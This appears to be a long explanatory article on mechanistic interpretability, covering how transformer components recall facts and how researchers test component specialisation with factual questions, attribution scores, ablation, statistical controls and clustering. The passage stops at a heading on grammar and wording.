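# Functional specialisation of language model components, probed by factual question answering

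## What are the components of a language model, and what would it mean for one to specialise?

A language model is functionally specialised if some parts of its network matter more for one kind of input than for another. Researchers look for specialisation by giving a model sets of factual questions, recording what each part does or switching parts off, and comparing the results across the sets. The questions are usually closed-book, meaning that the model has to answer from what it learned in training, without a document to consult. Factual questions suit this purpose because their answers are short and easy to mark, and because researchers can sort them by the person or place they are about, by school subject, or by wording.

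A component is any part of the network that a researcher can measure or switch off by itself, from a single neuron to a whole layer. Following one question through a model helps show what the components are.

### "What is the capital of France?"

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Experimenters often rewrite a factual question as an unfinished sentence, such as "The capital of France is", so that the next token should be "Paris".

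The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Each layer then adds something to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and there is one at every token position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer $\ell$ as two additions:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

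After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary and turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The final vector is, up to some rescaling, the sum of what all the blocks added, so one can ask how much each term contributed to the score for "Paris", and what happens if that term is removed.

The $\mathrm{Attn}$ term is the attention block, which consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions and copies a transformed mixture of their contents into the current position. Information about "France" can reach the position of "is" only through attention, because the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) block works on each position separately.

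Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, traced how a model recalls a country's capital, mainly in GPT-2 small, an old model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They used 15 countries in 15 wordings. Two heads, in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0), attended mostly to the country's name and copied it to the final position. When the researchers decoded the residual stream layer by layer, the country's name became noticeable at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10. They attribute much of the shift from "France" to "Paris" to a late MLP block, which adds a vector pointing towards the answer. The division of labour is not strict, however, because the layer-9 head could already map some countries to their capitals on its own, even when it received only the vector for the country's name.

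Geva and colleagues (2023) give a different, three-step account, summarised in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024). The model first enriches the vector at "France" with attributes of France, then passes information about the country and the relation to the last position, where attention layers extract the answer. The multilingual models in the 2024 paper also used MLP blocks for this last step. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) divides the attention heads that extract the answer into subject heads, which attend to the thing asked about; relation heads, which attend to what the prompt asks about it; and mixed heads, which attend to both. Given a prompt of the form "(athlete) plays the sport of", a relation head promotes many sports without favouring the correct one. Some subject heads activate regardless of the relation, so they promote irrelevant facts about the athlete.

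Transformers also differ in which components recall facts. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, scrambled the subject's vector in 17 models and then restored the clean output of one block at a time to see how far this recovered the right answer. Early MLP blocks accounted for most of the recovery in GPT and Llama models, while early attention blocks did in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. The idea that attention heads move facts and MLPs store them is therefore only a reasonable first guess about a new model.

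### The MLP block as a memory

The MLP block gets most of the attention in research on stored facts, because its output breaks up into one term per neuron. The idea goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Each neuron $j$ has a key $k_j$, a vector that the block compares with its input $x$, and a value $v_j$, a vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. Leaving out a constant term,

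$$m_j = f(x \cdot k_j), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j m_j v_j$$

where $f$ is a simple nonlinear function, for example one that sets negative numbers to zero. Training fixes $k_j$ and $v_j$. Only the activation $m_j$ depends on the text. To switch the neuron off, one sets $m_j$ to zero and its term drops out of the sum, as Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, do with whole groups of neurons. Llama and other recent models compute $m_j$ from two input matrices instead of one, but the sum keeps its form.

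Geva and colleagues studied what the keys respond to in a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. They picked 160 neurons at random, took the 25 training passages that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to find patterns in them. One neuron in layer 1 responded to passages ending in the word "substitutes", one in layer 10 to phrases expressing that something is part of a group, and one in layer 16 to television shows. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and an average of 3.6, which suggests that neurons may not each have a single job.

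A second hint comes from the sum of the neurons' outputs. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, so hundreds at a time. In at least about 68% of cases, the token ranked highest by the whole block's output was different from the top token of every individual neuron in it. "Paris" probably comes out on top because many small contributions add up.

Many recent models replace the single MLP block with a mixture-of-experts layer. This holds $N$ parallel feed-forward blocks, the experts $E_1, \dots, E_N$, and a small network called the router. As Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, set it out, the router computes a score $s_i$ for each expert from the token's vector, keeps the $k$ highest-scoring experts (the set $S$), and combines their outputs:

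$$y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}}$$

The other experts do not run for that token. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of the 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, so it uses about 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters per token. Some designs add shared experts that always run. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 2 of these, in addition to the 6 that its router picks out of 64. Each expert has its own neurons, with keys and values as above. The router chooses again for every token in every layer, so no single expert processes the whole France question. Researchers disagree about whether experts nonetheless divide the work by topic.

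### Why one neuron may not have one job

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things, and affects the output for each of them, is polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features (recognisable properties of the text, such as "this is about a French city") than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space that overlaps slightly with the others. Each feature is then spread across many neurons, which it shares with other features. If so, switching off one neuron should slightly impair answers to several unrelated groups of questions, and no group should depend on a single neuron. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models, and cite work showing that polysemantic neurons can appear even when the features do not outnumber the neurons.

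Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo the mixing. A researcher trains a small auxiliary network to rebuild the model's activation vector $h$ from a much longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all of which must be zero for any given token:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}} h + b), \qquad h \approx W_{\mathrm{out}} z$$

Here $\sigma$ is again a simple nonlinear function. Each entry of $z$, with its column of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$, is a latent. Researchers hope that each latent responds to one feature, whereas a neuron responds to several. However, Barez and colleagues report that retraining the same autoencoder from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of its latents. A general latent can also fail to respond when it should. For example, a latent for "starts with S" may stay at zero on the word "short" because a more specific latent for that word responds instead.

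It is also less clear than it was a few years ago that neurons are a worse unit than sparse autoencoder latents. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, tested both on the same benchmark. On a test of whether individual units pick up known properties of a text, latents in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B scored 0.846 and neurons scored 0.827. But a transformer with random weights scored 0.798, so the test barely distinguishes good units from bad ones, and the near-tie is weak evidence that neurons are as good as latents.

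Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". Keeping about 200 neurons and holding the others at their average activation preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct form, and sparse autoencoders gave no smaller set. The result depends on measuring the activations $m_j$. When the researchers used the coordinates of the block's output instead, they needed about a hundred times as many. However, the task tests grammar rather than factual recall, and a small set of neurons that matters for one task can also matter for others.

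Neurons may be even more specialised in mixture-of-experts models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tested how well a single neuron could detect each of 58 concepts, mostly to do with grammar, code and typesetting. Neurons inside experts did better than neurons in ordinary MLP blocks, and the advantage grew as the share of experts running per token fell. The test used the best layer and the best expert for each concept, and counted only tokens that the router had sent to that expert. The results therefore show that some neuron tracks each concept well, but not that a typical neuron tracks only one concept.

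### The questions

The choice of questions limits which groupings an experiment can find. There are four main kinds of question set.

Trivia sets such as TriviaQA collect questions written by quiz enthusiasts, for example which American-born Sinclair won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1930 (Sinclair Lewis). These questions are varied and natural, but they are not already sorted into groups. Entity question sets such as PopQA fill templates from a database, producing questions like "What is George Rankin's occupation?" Each question has a known entity and relation, so researchers can sort the questions by either one, or by how famous the entity is.

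The simplest kind of fact is relational, with a subject, a relation and an object, as in (France, capital, Paris). *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) established the approach with LAMA, a test that turns such facts into sentences with a gap, like "Dante was born in ___". Its largest general part covers 41 relations with up to 1,000 facts each. The researchers wrote one template per relation by hand and found that a different template could raise or lower the score, so they treated their results as a lower bound on a model's factual knowledge. With only one template per relation, the test also can't distinguish a component that responds to the wording "was born in" from one that handles birthplaces.

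Multiple-choice examinations are the fourth kind. MMLU, the best known, covers 57 subject areas from school mathematics to professional law. One astronomy question asks which of four statements about a type Ia supernova is true, and the correct answer is that it occurs in binary systems. The model usually answers with a letter, so components that compare the options or produce the letter "A" will matter in every subject area, whether or not they have anything to do with astronomy. Hong and colleagues used the same format for entities, with ten multiple-choice questions on each of 525 Wikipedia topics, and added a version in which the model writes its answer freely.

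### Three meanings of "specialised"

Suppose a researcher says that some component specialises in capital cities. The claim could mean any of three things.

*Selective response* is the weakest form of specialisation, in which a component is more active on questions about capitals than on other questions. Recording activations is enough to test for it.

*Decodability* means that a simple classifier can predict from the activations of a component, or a set of components, whether the question is about a capital. A hundred neurons can be decodable together even when none of them is selective alone. Barez and colleagues warn that the classifier may rely on something merely correlated with the group (here, most likely, the word "capital"), and that later layers may never use the information. They recommend also training the classifier on random labels to see how much of its accuracy comes from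 its own flexibility.

*Causal need* for that group alone is the most demanding criterion. Without the component, the model gets capitals wrong but still gets everything else right. Testing this requires ablation, which means replacing the component's output with zero, an average or its value on another input. Barez and colleagues score necessity and specificity separately. Necessity is the share of performance on the group that is lost. Specificity is the effect on that group divided by the summed effects on all the groups tested. If an ablation reduces accuracy on capitals from 80% to 20%, necessity is 0.75. If accuracy on the other two groups tested, currencies and birthplaces, also falls by 60 points each, specificity is only one third, the same as for a component that all three groups depend on equally.

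A component can be specialised in one of these senses but not in another. A neuron can respond strongly to questions about capital cities yet add a vector that makes no difference to the answer. A head that copies the subject's name forward may be as necessary for questions about birthplaces as for those about capitals. If ablating a component does no harm, the component may still have had a role, because others can sometimes make up for its loss.

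### Three strengths of "interpretable"

"Interpretable" is used just as loosely. At the least, it means that a component has a short, correct description, such as "active on names of countries". The description should be correct for most of what activates the component. Testing it only on the 25 passages that activate the component most makes it look more accurate than it is.

The next strength is *prediction*, where the description tells people how the component will affect the model's answers to questions they have not yet seen. Barez and colleagues propose measuring how much more accurately people predict a model's behaviour with an explanation than without one. Automated tests tend to be less demanding. In the test Ye and colleagues used, a language model describes a unit and then predicts which new texts will activate it. This checks the description against the unit's activations but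 does not test the unit's effect on any answer.

The strongest sense of specialisation is *clean control*, which means that someone can remove or change the component without disrupting anything else. RAVEL, one benchmark that Ye and colleagues ran, tests for this by altering one attribute of an entity, such as the capital of Japan, and checking that others, such as its continent, do not change. Finding the right component does not guarantee clean control. Barez and colleagues note that even a mechanism confirmed by experiment may not offer a reliable way to control the behaviour it produces.

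A component can be specialised in the causal sense and still be hard to interpret. For example, removing five hundred neurons might stop a model from answering questions about capitals and affect nothing else, yet all anyone could say about those neurons might be that they had the highest scores. Conversely, the head that copies the subject's name is easy to describe and its behaviour is fairly easy to predict, but it is of no use for telling one topic from another.

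## How can a set of questions show what a component does?

Most studies of specialisation follow roughly the same procedure. Researchers sort questions into groups, drop those that the model cannot answer, and give every component a score for each group. They then ablate the highest-scoring components for one group, measure how much the model's performance drops on every group, and compare this with the drop from ablating random components. Many also check whether similar groups of questions have similar sets of high-scoring components. Each step involves choices that can change the result.

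### Choosing the questions

The groups of questions should differ in the property of interest and in as little else as possible. If all the geography questions are short and all the law questions are long, a component that responds to question length will appear to specialise in law.

Some scores need paired prompts, which are nearly identical but have different answers, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is". In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) built such pairs for 46 tasks, from grammar to social reasoning, with the same number of tokens in both prompts. A score based on such pairs cannot detect anything the two prompts share. A neuron that detects requests for a capital city responds equally to the France and Japan prompts, so it scores zero. Finding it would require pairs that differ in the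 relation, such as "The capital of France is" and "The currency of France is".

Next, researchers remove the questions that the model gets wrong, because no component can be responsible for a correct answer the model doesn't give. Han and colleagues kept a pair only if the model got both prompts right, and dropped a task if this happened for fewer than 60% of its pairs (guessing would give 25%). They required both answers because a model that always says "Paris" gets the France prompt right without using the country's name. This filtering means the results apply only to things the model knows fairly well.

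### Scoring the components

The simplest score uses activations alone. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, looked for neurons devoted to particular school subjects or languages. For each neuron $n$ and group $d$ they computed $M_{d,n}$, the average size of the activation regardless of sign, and divided it by the sum over all $K$ groups:

$$\sigma_{d,n} = \frac{M_{d,n}}{\sum_{d'=1}^{K} M_{d',n}}$$

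A neuron's activation share for a group of questions is its average activation on that group divided by the sum of its average activations on all the groups. With four groups, a neuron without any preference has a share of 0.25 for each. A neuron with average activations of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 has a share of 0.6 for the first group. Armstrong and colleagues counted a neuron as strongly selective if its share for a group was above 0.6.

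The activation share takes little compute, but it measures only how selectively a neuron responds, not whether the neuron affects any answer. It also ignores scale, so a neuron whose activations are all a hundred times smaller gets the same share. The share also depends on which groups the researcher includes. Suppose the neuron above responds to country names and the first group is geography. If someone adds a history group that activates it just as much, its share for geography drops from 0.6 to 0.375, even though the model hasn't changed.

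To find out whether a neuron matters for the answer, researchers often use gradients. A gradient measures how much the output would change if one nudged the activation slightly, which can be a poor guide to what happens if the activation changes a lot. Integrated gradients therefore add up the gradient along the whole path from zero to the neuron's actual activation $\bar{w}$. In Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, the formula is essentially

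$$\alpha = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\gamma \bar{w})}{\partial w} \, d\gamma$$

where $P(w)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is $w$. Since only one activation changes along the path, the integral works out to $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, which is just the probability lost by zeroing that neuron. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.62 with the neuron and 0.50 without it, the score is 0.12. So for a single neuron, integrated gradients are zero ablation by another route, and share its weaknesses. If researchers save time by scaling many neurons at once, the equality holds only for the sum of their scores.

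The rule for selecting neurons matters as much as the score. Niu and colleagues kept neurons that reached 20% of the highest score in at least 70% of the prompts, then raised or lowered the 70% threshold in steps of 5 percentage points until between two and five neurons remained. Because the rule forces the final count into this range, the count does not show how concentrated the information is. The count before the adjustment, which they also used as a measure, is more informative.

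For large models the usual choice is attribution patching, which scores all neurons at once from a pair of prompts:

$$\mathrm{score}_i = \left(z_i^{\mathrm{orig}} - z_i^{\mathrm{alt}}\right) \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i^{\mathrm{orig}}$ and $z_i^{\mathrm{alt}}$ are the neuron's activations on the France and Japan prompts, and $L$ is the model's preference for "Paris" over "Tokyo". A neuron scores highly only if it responds differently to the two countries and the output is sensitive to it. Han and colleagues summed the scores over all pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1% of the neurons with positive scores, between 1,311 and 2,523 per model. They took the scores at the last token before the answer, so the scores leave out anything a neuron does earlier, at the position of "France". According to the three-step account of Geva and colleagues, the model gathers the country's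 attributes at that earlier position.

Attribution patching replaces a curve with a straight line. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write $\delta$ for the difference between the two activations and expand the true effect of swapping one for the other:

$$\Delta = \nabla L \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta + \dots$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. On factual prompts in five models, the average error on the five most important components was between 42% and 69% of the range of true effects, compared with 15% to 22% on a task about names. Adding the second term helped only a little with the factual prompts, for example reducing 69% to 66%. Zhang and Wang altered these prompts by replacing one token with a random one, so the approximation might be better for a milder change, such as one country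 for another.

Other tests also suggest treating the scores with caution. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that scores for connections between components accounted for only 27% of the variance in the true effects. *AtP* (2024) describes how the scores can miss attention heads that affect the answer. When a head's attention weight is already close to 0 or 1, a small nudge barely moves it, so the gradient is close to zero even if a large change would alter the answer.

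The choice of score can matter more than the choice of task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used two gradient-based scores to select attention heads and MLP blocks for the same six tasks. The sets selected for the same task with different scores had an overlap of only 0.23, while the sets selected for two different tasks with one of the scores had an overlap of 0.56. A high score is therefore best seen as a reason to test a component by ablation.

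### Switching components off

Ablating a component means replacing its output, which can be done in several ways. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over some reference texts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), for example, averages over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. Swapped-input ablation uses the output on the other prompt of the pair, so the neuron behaves as if the question were about Japan while the rest of the model processes France. Resample ablation is similar but uses the output on some other prompt, often picked at random.

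Zero, mean and resample ablation remove different things. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, while mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference texts. If the reference texts are all questions about capitals, mean ablation keeps whatever the component contributes to every such question, but if they are ordinary web pages, it removes that contribution too.

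Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all of these on one scale. Let $m$ be the midpoint between a neuron's activations on the two prompts of a pair, and $\Delta$ the activation on the alternative prompt minus that on the original (here $\Delta$ is a difference in activation, not an effect). Replacing the activation with $v$ is then a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

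The intact model is at $\lambda = 1$, the swapped input is at $-1$, and a value that favours neither prompt is at 0. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the alternative. Then $m = 2$ and $\Delta = -2$, and setting the activation to zero gives $\lambda = -2$, a stronger push towards the wrong answer than the swap. For a neuron with activations of 3 and $-3$, setting the activation to zero gives $\lambda = 0$. Zeroing many neurons at once therefore moves them to different values of $\lambda$.

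The kind of ablation affects how much accuracy falls. When Han and colleagues ablated neurons for one language task and tested one of their models on other language tasks, accuracy fell by 19.6 points with swapped inputs, 8.5 with zeros and 6.2 with averages. Swapped inputs do the most damage because they add evidence for the wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one. Damage figures from studies that used different kinds of ablation are therefore not comparable.

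### An invented example

Suppose a researcher has questions on geography, biology and law, and picks out the thousand neurons with the highest scores for geography. She then tests the model on 200 new questions on each subject, including ones it gets wrong. These numbers are illustrative.

| Accuracy (%) | Geography | Biology | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing ablated | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Geography set ablated | 62 | 69 | 59 |
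| Random set of equal size ablated | 78 | 68 | 59 |
| Net damage (points) | 16 | −1 | 0 |

Net damage is the accuracy after the random ablation minus the accuracy after the geography ablation:

$$D_{s \to g} = \mathrm{acc}_g(\text{random set}) - \mathrm{acc}_g(\text{set } s)$$

The geography score fell by 18 points, but removing any thousand neurons would have lowered it by about 2, so the net damage is 16. Repeating the experiment with the biology and law neurons gives two more rows of net damage, and the three rows make up the damage matrix. If each set of neurons matters only for its own question group, the large numbers lie on the diagonal. Large numbers across a whole row mean that every group depends on that set, while large numbers down a whole column mean that almost any ablation harms that group.

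The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200}} \approx 0.032$$

or about 3 points for an accuracy near 70%. Only the 16 stands out from the noise. The −1 does not mean that biology benefits from the loss of the geography neurons, and the 0 does not rule out a few points of real damage to law.

Both scores come from the same 200 questions, so the researcher can estimate the difference between the two ablations more precisely by comparing them question by question, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends. If she treated the 62% and the 78% as coming from separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 points. Suppose the model answered 40 questions correctly after the random ablation but wrongly after the geography ablation, and 8 the other way round. The net loss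 is 32 questions, or 16 points, and the question-by-question comparison gives a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the difference is almost five standard errors from zero.

Related questions make a measured accuracy less precise. If the 200 geography questions consist of ten each about 20 countries, the model may tend to get all ten right or all ten wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to adjust the standard error for such clusters. If the ten answers about a country are always all right or all wrong, each country counts as one observation, and the standard error of an accuracy near 70% rises from 3 points to about 10. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the usual standard errors for fewer than a few hundred questions, and many groupings by relation or subject area are smaller than that.

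Armstrong and colleagues summarise a damage matrix by dividing the average on the diagonal by the average off it, but this ratio is unstable when the off-diagonal average is near zero. In the invented row that average is −0.5, which gives a meaningless ratio of −32, and a tiny positive average would give a very large one. Li and Subramani subtract instead. Their specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own set, minus the average it loses when they ablate the other tasks' sets. In the invented example, geography loses 18 points when its own set is ablated. If it loses 5 points when the biology set is ablated and 3 when the law set is, its gap is $18 - 4 = 14$ points. Because the gap compares different sets on the same questions, an easily damaged group of questions does not automatically look specialised.

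### Controls

The random set in the example should match the tested set in size and in the kinds of component it contains. Li and Subramani drew theirs from the components outside the tested set and kept the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. Drawing many random sets is also better than drawing one. Armstrong and colleagues used a single random set of neurons throughout. One of their models scored 30.7% on 150 maths problems with nothing switched off and 36.0% with those neurons switched off. The improvement is probably noise, but every net figure for that model on that test uses the 36.0% as its baseline.

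A few neurons are highly active on every kind of text, and switching them off harms the model's performance on everything. Armstrong and colleagues therefore excluded the 0.1% of neurons with the highest average activation from both the selected and the random sets.

Researchers should also select components using one set of questions and test them on another. Among hundreds of thousands of neurons, some will seem important for one set of questions by chance, and they will seem important again if they are tested on the same set. Li and Subramani selected components on 1,000 examples per task and tested them on 200 others.

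Testing with new questions in the same wording is not enough, because a neuron that responds to the phrase "the capital of" would pass. A held-out paraphrase avoids this problem. For example, researchers can select neurons with "The capital of France is" and test them with "France's capital is". When testing methods for editing facts, Niu and colleagues also replaced the content words, reasoning that a model's knowledge that dentists treat toothaches should also cover tooth pain. The answer format can cause a similar problem. In a pilot by Armstrong and colleagues, the model's internal states grouped by predicted answer letter, so the team then left out the answer options when recording activations.

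Another control is to repeat the analysis on a model too weak for the task, as Han and colleagues did with GPT-2 small. It got both prompts right in 77% of language pairs but in less than 10% of pairs in each of the three kinds of reasoning task. If the groupings came only from the vocabulary of the prompts, they should appear in GPT-2 small too, but only the division between language and reasoning did. This makes the vocabulary explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because GPT-2 small is also hundreds of times smaller than the main models and may represent the words less well.

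### Comparing and clustering the sets

Researchers can also compare the selected sets directly. The Jaccard index of two sets is

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two sets of 1,000 neurons with 200 in common have an index of $200/1800$, or about 0.11. The index expected by chance depends on the size of the sets. If each set contains a fraction $\rho$ of all neurons, picked at random, the index is about $\rho/(2-\rho)$, which is 1% for sets of 2% and 0.05% for sets of 0.1%. An index of 1% is therefore about what chance would produce for the larger sets, but about twenty times the chance value for the smaller ones.

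Low overlap can also result from how neurons are scored. A neuron's activation shares add up to 1, so a high share for geography leaves little for biology, and sets selected by activation share will tend to be separate whatever the model does. Armstrong and colleagues used sets of 2% of neurons, and most pairs of school subjects overlapped by far less than 1%. That is lower than for random sets, but it is not evidence that the subjects use separate mechanisms. Overlap also depends on the cut-off. In Han and colleagues' study, tasks of the same kind overlapped 5.4 times as much as tasks of different kinds when the sets contained the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times as much with the top 5%.

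A set of components chosen for a whole group of questions can also hide differences between the questions. Li and Subramani selected the top 10% of components for each example separately, then measured what share of these were in the top 10% for at least half of the task's examples. The median was 89% with one score and 78% with the other for attention heads and MLP blocks, but only about 4% with either score for neurons. Each neuron in a "geography set" could likewise matter for only a few of the questions.

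With many groups, researchers can let an algorithm sort them. Hierarchical clustering starts with each question group by itself, merges the two that overlap most, and repeats this until a chosen number of clusters remains. The adjusted Rand index then measures how well the clusters match the categories that the researchers expected:

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{R - E[R]}{1 - E[R]}$$

$R$ is the share of pairs of question groups that the two sortings either both put together or both keep apart. $E[R]$ is the value expected by chance for clusters of these sizes. The adjusted index is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for chance. Suppose we expect physics, chemistry and mathematics in one cluster and history, law and philosophy in the other, but the algorithm puts mathematics with the humanities. The two sortings agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, so $R$ is 0.67. $E[R]$ is 0.51, which gives an adjusted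 index of only 0.32. One misplaced group lowers the index this much because there are so few groups.

A permutation test can check whether a match is due to chance. Han and colleagues shuffled the category labels of their tasks 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled labels fitted the overlaps as well as the real ones did. Such a test can rule out chance, but not a shared vocabulary or format, which would also make groups cluster. The clustering algorithm returns the requested number of clusters even if the overlaps are pure noise.

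### Why ablation can mislead

The most studied problem is compensation, where the rest of the model makes up for part of the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied it in a 7-billion-parameter model, using prompts such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured how much each layer added directly to the score of the model's top answer, and how much that score fell when they ablated the layer by replacing its output with its output on another prompt. For most layers and prompts, the score fell by less than the layer had directly added, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after an earlier one was ablated, and late MLP blocks that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same behaviour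 across model sizes and families, though the repair is only partial.

Ablating a component can miss almost all of its importance if other components compensate for the loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in GPT-2 small, where the model is given that Mary and John went to the store and has to predict that John gave the drink to Mary. Three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing "Mary" to the output. Removing all three changes the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing both sets at once does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

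Ahmad and colleagues argue that components that seem to "take over" after an ablation were often already working against the ablated component. They had four models judge statements true or false, gradually weakened the one or two neurons most responsible for the judgement, and tracked 81 later neurons and similar units. Of these, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the weakening, and 52 of those were what they call counterweights, which already opposed the main neurons in the intact model. If a counterweight cancels a quarter of a neuron's contribution, the net loss from removing the neuron is only three quarters of that contribution, even though no backup has switched on. In either case, the damage from ablating one component alone does not measure how much that component was contributing.

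One remedy is to ablate several components together. Gong and colleagues rank each head by how much its effect grows once the main heads are ablated, which identifies the known backups far better than scores from the intact model. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, use the Shapley value, a unit's average contribution across all combinations of intact and ablated units. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, ablating one at a time gives both zero importance, while the Shapley value gives each half the credit. Dixit and colleagues applied it to Mixtral's 256 experts, partly with questions about capital cities. The number of combinations doubles with every extra unit, so in practice researchers have to sample them, and the method is hard to extend to hundreds of thousands of neurons.

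Ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance. Every component reads from the same residual stream, so zeroing an irrelevant one may push later, relevant components into states that never occur in normal use, as *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains. Comparing against a random set of equal size corrects for this only in part, because selected neurons are often more active than average, and zeroing them then disturbs the residual stream more. Matching the random set for activation as well would make the comparison fairer.

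Finally, the model may need a component that stores nothing about the topic. Using one of their scores, Li and Subramani selected 17 of the heads and MLP blocks in Llama-3.2-3B for all six of their tasks, which ranged from addition to school science. Three of the 17 were heads, and one of these attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text. Across their models, ablating the heads and MLP blocks selected for a task lowered performance on it by only 0.7 or 5.4 points more than ablating those selected for another task, depending on which score was used to select them.

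Even the invented geography set, which passes the specificity test, has several possible explanations. Its neurons might store facts about places, respond to place names in the question, or raise the probability of place names in the answer. In all three cases, ablating them would hurt performance on geography questions but not on biology questions. Distinguishing these explanations requires questions that vary one thing at a time, such as questions about several relations for the same country, or different questions that all have the answer "Paris".

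## Is a single fact stored in a few neurons?

The claim that a language model stores each fact in a few neurons goes back to Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied BERT, an early language model that fills in a blank in a sentence instead of continuing a text. For a typical fact, they identified about four MLP neurons out of nearly 37,000, and switching these off made the correct answer less probable. Later experiments confirm that a few neurons can shift an answer, but most of these experiments also suggest that those neurons don't store the fact.

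### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues used 27,738 relational facts, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), covering 34 relations with about nine wordings each. They scored every neuron by integrated gradients at the position of the blank, keeping high scorers shared by most wordings until the facts of a relation had between two and five neurons on average. Niu and colleagues later reused this selection rule. The reasoning is that different wordings share the fact but not the grammar or vocabulary, so neurons common to most wordings should relate to the fact.

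The method found an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. Two facts shared an average of 1.23 of these neurons if they had the same relation, but only 0.09 if they had different relations. So even by this method, some of a fact's neurons seem to belong to the relation.

Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen for high activation instead of high attribution changed it by less than 2% either way. The 29% is relative, so a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43, and the model might well still give the right answer. Some drop is also expected because the neurons were selected using a score that measures the effect of zeroing each one alone.

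A better test used web texts that had not been used to select the neurons. The neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on texts that contained both the subject and the answer (with the answer blanked out), against 0.019 on texts that contained only the subject. The neurons for Ireland's capital were most active on sentences stating that Dublin is the capital, and least active on sentences that only recommended Dublin to visitors. This rules out neurons that respond to any mention of Ireland, but the neurons could still respond to capitals in general. Testing that would require a comparison with sentences about the capitals of other countries.

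The damage is most clearly selective for a whole relation, such as place of birth, rather than for a single fact. The researchers took the 20 neurons that turned up most often among the facts of one relation and set their value vectors to zero. They then measured perplexity, which rises as the model gives the correct words lower probabilities. For place of birth, perplexity rose by 107% on that relation and by 1% on the others. For place of work, the increases were 141% and 10%.

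### Grammar and wording

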